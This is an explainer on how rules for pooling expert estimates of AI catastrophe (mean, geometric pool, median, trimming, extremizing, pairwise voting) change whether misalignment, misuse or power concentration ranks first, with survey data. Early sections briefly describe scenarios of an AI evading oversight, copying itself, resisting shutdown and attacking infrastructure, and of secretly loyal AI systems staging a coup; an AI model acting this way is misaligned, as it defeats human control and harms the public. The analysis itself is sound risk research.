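# How pooling divergent estimates of AI catastrophe changes which risk ranks first

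## Three kinds of AI catastrophe and what an estimate of one says

Researchers, company leaders and forecasters often estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, and their estimates differ widely. The industry calls this estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave no number but considered an AI doomsday a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

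An overall estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is of limited use to a government or charity deciding what to work on, because AI could do great harm in several ways that call for different defences. AI systems might act against their makers' intentions, people might use AI as a weapon, or a small group might use it to take power. Experts disagree about the size of each risk as well as the total. Anyone who wants to rank the three must first combine many people's estimates into one figure per risk, and they can use more than one formula to do it.

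### Misalignment, misuse and concentration

Misalignment risk is the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In the scenario Axios describes, a very capable system evades human oversight, copies itself, resists attempts to shut it down and attacks infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. Nobody orders the attack, which happens because the system acquired unwanted goals in training and its developers noticed too late.

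Misuse risk is the chance that people cause a catastrophe by deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance with weapons or cyberattacks. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines hackers backed by a rogue state releasing a highly adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system. The virus spreads through interconnected AI systems into banking, healthcare and defence. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, and economic collapse and mass panic follow.

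Concentration risk is the chance that AI lets a small group seize or lock in extreme power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove that check. In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually an army deploys some of these systems, and they stage a coup. The categories can overlap, since the systems used in such a coup could themselves be misaligned.

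### A probability with no frequency behind it

Someone who gives a 10% probability to one of these catastrophes is reporting a degree of belief, or subjective probability. They think the catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball at random from an urn of ten balls. Degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, so the chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it.

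We have no count of AI catastrophes to check such a belief against. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasts this with rain, where forecasters have physics and centuries of records, and with plane crashes, where they have over 100 years of safety data. We can also easily score a weather forecaster's 30% by collecting all the days that got that forecast and checking whether it rained on about three in ten. A catastrophe that would end civilisation can happen at most once, and either outcome is compatible with a forecast of 10%. A tally of past deaths from AI would not help much either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it would probably yield a very low figure, and that figure would describe current technology instead of the future systems people worry about.

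Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, and that averaging experts' hunches only combines many baseless numbers into a single baseless one. The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

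The objection that these numbers are not measurements is correct, but it is less clear that anyone can do without them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the best-known survey of AI researchers, argues that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already relying on a guess about the harms, usually an unstated one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a middle position, that expert judgement may be the best evidence there is, but analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not always ask for a probability. It is reasonable to treat the numbers as reports of what informed people believe and to be suspicious of their precision.

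### Mean and median in the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 did. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a random group of 655 respondents how likely it was that, within a century, AI advances would either wipe out humanity or disempower it about as severely and permanently. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

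The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The two differ here because the answers are skewed. No answer can be below 0%, so the low answers cluster near the bottom, while a minority of much higher ones pulls the mean up. For example, the invented answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 14% and 50% have a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. If the highest answer rose from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.4% and the median would not change. If the lowest fell from 1% to one in a million, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

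These figures are easy to confuse with the answers to a neighbouring question that all participants received. They had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then estimate the chance that the long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was also 5%, but the mean was 9%.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. That is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the mean, which a modest number of very worried respondents could still raise. The survey is also three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described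 the results as coming soon, and the 2023 figures appear to be the latest published.

An estimate like this depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers put a nearly identical question to the audience of a Harvard event. The median was in the 40% to 60% band, so the mean and median roughly agreed. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and AI had progressed for more than two years in between.

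### What an estimate has to specify

The statement "there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" means little until its author specifies the event, how much harm counts, by when, and under what conditions.

Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Even carefully worded questions can get inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues asked a second random group about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances with no time limit, and a third about the same outcome when caused by human inability to control AI, which is close to misalignment risk. The third question describes a narrower event, so its answers should have been lower, but they were higher, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, more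 than chance would usually produce. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to picture.

The threshold for counting harm as a catastrophe matters even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over several rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. On that definition, the experts put the probability of catastrophe at about 17% for misalignment, 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Different people took part, so the threshold cannot explain the whole gap, but a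 ranking that took one risk's figure from the survey and another's from the tournaments would be worthless.

A death count is a particularly poor measure of concentration risk, since a coup could put a country under permanent dictatorship with few casualties. Saeri and colleagues listed authoritarian lock-in as a catastrophe in its own right, at the same level as a million deaths, though they concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million.

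Retelling an estimate can distort its time horizon. Shendruk quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic as putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% "within the next decade", and a few lines later restates this as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the first four, because 0.9 raised to the power 0.4 is roughly 0.96.

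The conditions behind an estimate are the part people most often leave unstated. The percentages from Saeri and colleagues assume that organisations and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI. When the same experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts instead, their estimates fell to 9% for misalignment, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for power centralisation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress.

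An unconditional estimate is an average over such scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the two safeguard scenarios were the only possibilities. Someone who accepts 17% and 9% for misalignment and thinks the scenarios equally likely should answer 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 9% = 13%. A colleague who accepts the same two figures but is 90% sure that the safeguards will come should answer 9.8%. The two agree about AI and differ only in their political forecasts, but a reader who saw only their final estimates couldn't tell.

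### Odds and log odds

Opinions can be compared as odds or log odds as well as probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, an increase of one in the log odds multiplies the odds by ten.

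| Probability | Odds | Odds as a number | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.0204 | −1.69 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.0010 | −3.00 |

The person at 0.1% and the person at 2% are only 1.9 percentage points apart, while the person at 60% is 58 points above the one at 2%. In log odds, the step from 0.1% to 2% is 1.31 units and the step from 2% to 60% is 1.87, so the disagreement between the two sceptics is serious on this scale. Likewise, going from 0.1% to 1% is about as large a step in log odds as going from 1% to 10%.

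Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, it multiplies everyone's odds by ten, so everyone moves up one unit on the log odds scale. The person at 0.1% goes to 1%, the person at 2% to 17%, and the person at 60% to 94%.

The extra resolution at the low end is useful only if people mean the numbers they write there, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart about extinction risk from AI. The low answers came from people who were first shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own median, since a researcher who believed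 the risk was 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. It accepts, however, that many of its 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That would not harm the median and would barely affect the mean, but it matters in log odds, where 1% and 0.0001% are four units apart and 0% has no finite value.

### First in probability and first in priority

A pooling rule is a formula that combines many people's estimates of a risk into a single figure, the pooled probability. When we compare pooling rules, the risk that ranks first is the one of the three with the highest pooled probability. Additional money is not necessarily best spent on reducing that risk.

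Severity is one reason, because a 20% chance of killing a million people means 200,000 expected deaths, while a 2% chance of killing all eight billion means 160 million. Martin therefore scored likelihood and severity separately. Among scenarios that begin with human decisions, Martin rated gradual social decay the most plausible but only moderate to low in severity, and judged war the biggest threat because it was more severe, though less plausible. Surveys that ask about "concern" combine the two, so it is unclear from the answers whether respondents found a scenario likely or disastrous. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 73% of respondents thought dangerous groups making powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so of authoritarian rulers controlling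 their populations.

Priority also depends on tractability (how far effort would reduce the risk) and neglect (how little effort others already make). Majorities of the AI researchers called the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it, very important or among the most important in the field, and harder than other AI problems, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, safeguards cut the figure for weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and the figure for power centralisation by seven. This might mean that the risk from weapons and cyberattacks is more tractable, or only that its figure was higher to begin with and had more room to fall.

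Weighing these risks still requires a probability for each. If one expert puts misalignment at 60% and another at 0.1%, while both put misuse at a few percent, the pooling rule alone may determine which risk ranks first. This leaves open whether any rule should decide the ranking, even when the experts disagree because they see the world differently.

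## How the pooling rules work and why they put different risks first

Suppose five forecasters each estimate the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment, from misuse and from concentration of power. They use the same definition of catastrophe, the same deadline and the same assumptions about safeguards, so their answers differ only because their beliefs differ. The table gives made-up estimates for each forecaster, in percent.

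| Forecaster | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 |

Each column is a separate yes-or-no question, so a forecaster's answers don't have to add up to 100%. The forecasters nearly agree about misuse, with estimates between 3% and 5%. The highest estimate for misalignment is 600 times the lowest, and the highest for concentration is 200 times the lowest. Any of the three risks can rank first depending on the pooling rule, and a majority vote produces no winner.

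### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is the ordinary average. If n forecasters give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean for misalignment is (60 + 20 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 5 = 16.5%. The means for misuse and concentration are 4.2% and 5.3%, so misalignment ranks first by a wide margin. Forecaster 1 contributes 60 of the 82.6 points in the misalignment sum, while forecasters 4 and 5 together contribute 0.6.

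*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the rule to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. The general version multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results, with weights that add up to one. Here every forecaster has the same weight.

### Averaging the log odds

To calculate the geometric pool, first convert each probability into odds, o₁ to oₙ. Then take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them together and taking the nth root:

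pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The last step is to convert the pooled odds back into a probability. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the log odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents as perhaps the most natural way to think of the rule.

The five log odds for misalignment, in base 10, are 0.18, −0.60, −1.69, −2.30 and −3.00. Their average is −1.48, which corresponds to odds of 0.033 and a probability of 3.2%. The average is −1.37 (4.1%) for misuse and −1.75 (1.7%) for concentration, so misuse now ranks first. Its probability is almost unchanged from 4.2% in the linear pool, while misalignment's is four fifths lower and concentration's is two thirds lower.

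Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives incoherent results. The geometric mean of the five misalignment probabilities is 2.6%, and the geometric mean of the five probabilities of no misalignment catastrophe is 79.2%, so the two add up to 81.8% instead of 100%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% means dividing 2.6 by 81.8, which gives 3.2% again, because the rescaled rule is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

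The linear pool (the arithmetic mean) and the geometric pool give similar results when the estimates are moderate. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) pools reports of 30% and 80% and gets 55% from the linear pool and 57% from the geometric pool. The gap is much larger when one estimate is close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden) pools 0.1% and 50% and gets about 25% from the linear pool and about 3% from the geometric pool. The choice of rule can therefore reverse a ranking even with only two forecasters. If both of them put a second risk at 10%, its pooled probability is 10% under either rule, so it ranks below the disputed risk in the linear pool and above it in the geometric pool.

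When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric pool is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the gap tends to widen as the estimates spread out. This pattern holds in the example despite its single 60% estimate. If two risks have the same arithmetic mean, the one that forecasters disagree about more usually has the lower geometric pool. In the example, the forecasters agree about misuse and disagree about the other two risks, so misuse moves from last place to first.

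### Taking the middle answer

The sorted estimates for misalignment are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 20% and 60%, so the median, the middle estimate, is 2%. The medians for misuse and concentration are 4% and 8%, so concentration ranks first.

This result is odd because only forecaster 3, of the five, considers concentration the most likely catastrophe. The other four all think misalignment is more likely than concentration. Forecaster 3 happens to have the middle estimate on each of the three questions, so the median ranking is the same as forecaster 3's.

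Francis Galton (1907) argued in a letter to *Nature* that a vote on a quantity must settle on the median, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure. He had collected about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox at an English fair. Dietrich and List (2026) report in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. They also state the majority argument more exactly: with an odd number of people, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

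The argument holds for each of the three medians separately. A majority accepts that 8% is not too high for concentration, and a majority accepts that 2% is not too low for misalignment. But a majority need not accept ranking concentration above misalignment, and here four of the five forecasters reject that order.

Unlike an average, the median of an odd number of estimates does not depend on whether they are expressed as probabilities or log odds. Dietrich and List contrast temperature with earthquake severity. Averaging temperatures in Celsius and converting the result to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first and then averaging. But if people may choose freely between a linear and a logarithmic scale for earthquake severity, the average depends on their choice. The same is true of probabilities and log odds, so one set of forecasts has two rival averages. Converting between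 probabilities and log odds keeps the estimates in the same order, however, so the same estimate is in the middle on both scales.

With an even number of forecasters, the choice of scale matters again. If forecaster 3 drops out, the two middle estimates for misalignment are 0.5% and 20%, and the usual practice is to take their midpoint. The midpoint in probability is 10.3%, which puts misalignment first, ahead of misuse at 4.5% and concentration at 4.2%. The midpoint in log odds is 3.4%, which puts misalignment behind misuse, still at about 4.5%. Taking the lower of the two middle estimates, another convention that Dietrich and List mention, also puts misuse first.

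### Trimming the ends

The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the k lowest and k highest of n estimates and averages the n − 2k that remain. It equals the arithmetic mean if k is zero and the median if only one estimate remains. Dropping one estimate at each end leaves 0.5%, 2% and 20% for misalignment, which average 7.5%, compared with trimmed means of 5.5% for concentration and 4.3% for misuse. Misalignment still ranks first, but dropping two at each end puts concentration first, so the ranking can depend on how much is trimmed.

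People also trim forecasts before pooling them geometrically. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. It removed the highest and lowest forecasts, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Applied to the five forecasters, this procedure gives 4.3% for misuse, 3.0% for concentration and 2.9% for misalignment. Misuse still ranks first, as it does in the untrimmed geometric pool, but concentration moves ahead of misalignment.

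Trimming generally removes different people from different questions. It drops forecasters 1 and 5 on misalignment and forecasters 2 and 5 on concentration, so the resulting ranking compares the views of partly different groups. Trimming can also remove the moderate forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes this as a remedy for overconfidence in a linear pool of probability distributions, because it widens the combined distribution.

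The table collects the pooled figures, in percent.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 16.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | Misalignment |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 7.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 | Misalignment |
| Geometric pool | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | Misuse |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 8 | Concentration |

### A majority vote that goes in a circle

Someone who distrusts the exact numbers might use only each forecaster's ranking of the risks. They would compare the risks in pairs and rank one above the other if more forecasters give it the higher probability.

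Misuse beats misalignment by 3 to 2, with the votes of forecasters 3, 4 and 5. Concentration beats misuse by 3 to 2, with the votes of forecasters 1, 2 and 3. But misalignment beats concentration by 4 to 1, with only forecaster 3 against, even though the first two results would put misalignment last. Each risk loses to one of the others, so the vote has no winner.

Such a cycle is called Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. Forecasters 1 and 2 rank misalignment first, concentration second and misuse third. Forecaster 3 ranks concentration first, misuse second and misalignment third. Forecasters 4 and 5 rank misuse first, misalignment second and concentration third. Each forecaster's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle because a different majority decides each contest.

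A committee that votes on one pair and then sets the winner against the remaining risk will still get an answer, but the answer will be whichever risk it left out of the first vote. If it starts with misuse against misalignment, misuse wins and then loses to concentration. If it starts with concentration against misuse, concentration wins and then loses to misalignment. If it starts with misalignment against concentration, misalignment wins and then loses to misuse.

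Other ways of counting don't produce a single winner either. Counting only first choices leaves misalignment and misuse tied with two votes each, ahead of concentration with one. Ignoring the narrowest result would break the cycle, but two contests tie for narrowest at 3 to 2. Misalignment lost one of them and misuse lost the other, and each wins overall if its own defeat is ignored.

### Why the winners differ

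The two averages and the vote can be seen as different ways of adding up the same five comparisons. The table shows how far each forecaster puts misalignment above misuse, with a minus sign where misuse is higher.

| Forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +55.0 | +1.45 | Misalignment |
| 2 | +15.0 | +0.68 | Misalignment |
| 3 | −2.0 | −0.31 | Misuse |
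| 4 | −3.5 | −0.92 | Misuse |
| 5 | −2.9 | −1.49 | Misuse |
| Result | +12.3 on average | −0.12 on average | Misuse, 3 to 2 |

The difference between two arithmetic means equals the average of the individual differences. Forecaster 1's gap of 55 points is more than six times the combined gaps of forecasters 3, 4 and 5, so those three have almost no influence on the linear pool. Their influence could not have been much greater, because someone who puts misuse at 3% can put misalignment at most three points lower.

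Log odds have no such floor. Forecaster 5 thinks misuse is about 30 times as likely as misalignment, a slightly larger gap than forecaster 1's in the opposite direction. The average is −0.12, so misuse is narrowly ahead in the geometric pool.

Pairwise voting ignores the size of the gaps. Forecaster 5 puts misalignment 0.05 points above concentration and forecaster 1 puts it 52 points above, but each gets one vote. Pairwise voting is also the only one of the rules that can produce a cycle, where one risk beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The other rules can't, because they give each risk its own number, and numbers always have a consistent order.

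The median does not fit this scheme, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. For misalignment minus concentration, the five gaps are +52, +10, −6, +0.1 and +0.05 points. Their median is +0.1, but the gap between the two medians is 2 − 8 = −6. The median rule finds the middle answer to each question before comparing the two, which discards the information about who ranked which risk higher.

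### Extreme answers and zeros

If forecaster 5 cuts their misalignment estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 16.52% to 16.50%. The geometric pool falls from 3.2% to 1.3%, which moves misalignment from second place to last. If forecaster 5 stays at 0.1% and forecaster 1 raises theirs from 60% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 22.5% and the geometric pool rises to 4.5%, which puts misalignment first in the geometric ranking. The median stays at 2% in both cases.

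With geometric pooling of five forecasts, multiplying any one forecaster's odds by some factor multiplies the pooled odds by the fifth root of that factor, whatever the starting odds. Forecaster 5's change divides their odds by 100, which divides the pooled odds by about 2.5. Forecaster 1's change multiplies their odds by six, from 1.5 to 9, which multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.4.

A tiny change in an estimate near zero can therefore have the same effect as a large change in the middle of the range. Forecaster 1 has to go above 85% to put misalignment first in the geometric pool, while Forecaster 5 can do it by going from 0.1% to 0.4%. Few people could explain why they believed 0.1% rather than 0.4%. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the wording of the question moved people's answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, so there is little reason to trust estimates this small to within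 a factor of four.

An estimate of exactly zero is an extreme case of the same problem. If forecaster 5 writes 0% for misalignment, the product of the odds is zero, so the pooled probability is zero whatever the other four believe. But if one of them writes 100%, the formula requires dividing zero by zero, and Tammet and colleagues note that software that returns 50% in this case is following a convention, not the rule. In their 2014 chapter, Dietrich and List allow geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero. The linear pool and the median work normally with zeros.

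Geometric pooling of real survey answers therefore usually requires replacing the zeros with a small number, and the choice of number can change the ranking. If forecaster 5's zero is replaced with 0.1%, misalignment pools to 3.2% and ranks second. With 0.01% it pools to 2.0% and still ranks second, but with 0.001% it pools to 1.3% and ranks last.

Setting the same minimum for every question doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the survey form accepts nothing below 1%, so forecasters 4 and 5 must enter 1% for both misalignment and concentration. The geometric pool then gives 5.7% for misalignment, 4.1% for misuse and 3.7% for concentration. Misalignment now ranks first instead of misuse, although no forecaster has changed their mind, and an analyst who received only the completed forms couldn't tell that the minimum had changed the ranking.

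The median is also sensitive to changes in estimates, but mainly those near the middle of the range. If forecaster 3 lowers the estimate for concentration from 8% to 3%, the median falls by the same amount and misuse ranks first. Neither the linear nor the geometric pool changes its top-ranked risk. The median is least stable when the estimates near the middle are far apart, as 0.4% and 8% are here.

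### Exaggerating on purpose

Galton complained that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a remark quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, part of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton. A forecaster who wants to influence the result might exploit this by reporting a more extreme estimate than their honest one.

Dietrich and List define manipulation as misreporting one's estimate to bring the group's figure closer to one's real opinion. Under averaging, anyone who finds the group's figure too low can raise it by overstating their own. Forecaster 1, who believes 60%, can raise the group's figure from 16.5% to 24.5% by writing 100%. Forecaster 5, who wants a lower figure, can reduce it by only 0.02 points by writing zero. When most estimates are low, averaging gives alarmists much more room to exaggerate than it gives sceptics.

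In the geometric pool, forecaster 1 can raise the pooled figure from 3.2% to 10.8% by writing 99.9%, and forecaster 5 can reduce it to 0.2% by writing one in a billion. A rule against zeros does not prevent the reduction, since one in a billion is above zero.

Under the median, neither forecaster can gain by misreporting. Forecaster 1's estimate is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing. Lowering it can only leave the median where it is or reduce it, which forecaster 1 does not want. Dietrich and List prove that the median protects against this kind of misreporting in general. Trimming also helps, because it drops exaggerated answers at the ends of the range.

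The protection against manipulation applies to each pooled figure but not to the ranking. Forecaster 2's true estimate for concentration is 10%. By writing 0% instead, forecaster 2 could lower the median for concentration from 8% to 0.4% and put misuse first. This moves the group's figure away from forecaster 2's true estimate, so it doesn't count as manipulation under Dietrich and List's definition. But a forecaster who cared mainly about keeping concentration out of first place would still have reason to do it. When a ranking will guide funding, some experts may care more about the order than about the percentages.

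### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from 50%. As *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines it, a probability below one half moves closer to zero and a probability above one half moves closer to one. The usual method is to multiply the average log odds by a factor d greater than one:

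extremized log odds = d × average log odds

The reason for extremizing is that forecasters may have different evidence. In an example from Dietrich and List's 2014 chapter, several climate experts each put an event at 10% because each has separate evidence against it. Someone with all of that evidence would go below 10%, but the average of the experts' estimates stays at 10%. Similarly, Tammet and colleagues consider two reports of 80%, each based on independent evidence and starting from even odds. Multiplying the odds (4 × 4 = 16) gives the correct combined probability of 94%. With two forecasters, this is the same as extremizing with d = 2. If they had the same evidence, multiplying the odds would count it twice.

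With d = 2, the geometric pools in the five-forecaster example fall to about 0.19% for misuse, 0.11% for misalignment and 0.03% for concentration. The order stays the same because multiplying all the average log odds by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher. This is also true of a factor below one, which would suit forecasters who exaggerate. The choice of d can therefore greatly change the estimated size of the risks, but it doesn't affect their ranking.

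This holds only if the adjustment is the same for every risk. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) analyses a version in which the experts' average moves away from their prior, meaning what they would have believed before seeing their own evidence, instead of away from 50%. In log odds the formula becomes

extremized log odds = prior + d × (average log odds − prior)

where the prior is also in log odds. Each risk could have its own prior. Suppose that it is 2% for misuse, because people have attacked one another with new technologies before, and 1% for the other two. With d = 2 the results are 9.7% for misalignment, 8.3% for misuse and 3.0% for concentration. Misalignment overtakes misuse because its pooled odds are 3.3 times its prior odds, and for misuse the ratio is only 2.1. All three figures have also gone up, since each average was above its prior. An analyst who extremizes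 in this way needs to defend the priors, because they can decide the ranking.

### When all the rules agree

If every forecaster considers one risk more likely than another, every rule described here ranks them that way. Each forecaster's gap between the two risks is then positive, in both percentage points and log odds, so the average gap is positive on either scale and the vote is unanimous. The more likely risk also has the higher median. With an odd number of forecasters, more than half put the less likely risk at or above its median, and each of them puts the other risk higher still, so the other risk's median must be higher. By the same reasoning, the more likely risk has the higher estimate at every position in the sorted lists, so its trimmed mean is higher too.

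Disagreement about the size of the risks affects their ranking only when forecasters also disagree about their order. If one forecaster put misalignment at 60% and misuse at 30%, and another put them at 0.1% and 0.05%, the choice of rule would not change the order. One dissenter can be enough for the choice of rule to affect the ranking. Forecaster 3 is the only one who puts concentration above misalignment, yet concentration has the higher median.

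The rules can also agree without unanimity. If the estimates for each risk are close together, as they are for misuse, the mean, the median and the geometric pool are nearly equal. All three rules then rank the risks in the same order, as long as the gaps between risks are larger than the differences between the rules' results for each risk.

More generally, suppose the estimates for each of two risks are sorted from highest to lowest, and those for the first risk are higher at every position. Both kinds of average, the median and the trimmed mean must then all rank the first risk higher, but a vote might not. For example, if three forecasters put one risk at 3%, 5% and 9%, and the same three, in the same order, put another at 4%, 8% and 2%, the first risk is ahead at every position in the sorted lists, but two of the three forecasters think the second is more likely.

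## What published expert surveys show about the ranking

In the example of the five invented forecasters, the pooling rule can decide which risk ranks first, but real experts might disagree less or in a different pattern. Few surveys have asked about misalignment, misuse and concentration of power side by side. In the most detailed one, a 2025 study by Saeri and colleagues, misuse ranks first, but by a margin too small to rely on.

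### The Delphi study's ranking

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds from September to November 2025, using the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The participants included professors, government policymakers, risk specialists from financial firms, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 24 kinds of risk in the study, "weapons & cyberattacks" is the closest to misuse, "power centralization" to concentration, and "AI misalignment" to misalignment.

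For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to rights and democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the most severe level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe.

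| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | about 17% |
| Mean chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 | 3.44 or lower |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% | 21.6% or lower |

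Saeri and colleagues report that safeguards reduce the figure for misalignment by eight points to 9%. The 17% before safeguards is the sum of those two rounded numbers, so it could be off by a point either way. Misalignment is not among the top five risks for severity or concern, so it scores no higher than the fifth risk on either measure.

Misuse ranks first, concentration second and misalignment third in every row, but the gaps are small. The ranges in brackets are 95% bootstrap intervals. They show how much the mean moves when a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the actual one, counting some experts more than once and leaving others out. The intervals for weapons and cyberattacks and for power centralization each contain the means of the other two risks. If we treat the two panels as separate samples, the three-point gap between them is about two thirds of its standard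 error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

The intervals only measure how much the result depends on which experts took part. They would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Such worry would raise all the figures but change the ranking only if it raised some more than others.

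Mean severity is a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. It weights the five severity levels by the points an expert gave them, so an expert who splits the points equally between "substantial" (level 3) and "severe" (level 4) has a mean of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe. An expert who gives 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor has the same mean but sees a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the survey results, false information scored 3.44 for severity, almost level with weapons and cyberattacks, but its estimated chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%.

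In the pragmatic safeguards row, these three risks stay in the same order, but other risks overtake misalignment. The experts put environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, both above misalignment's 9%. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, so its figure is especially uncertain.

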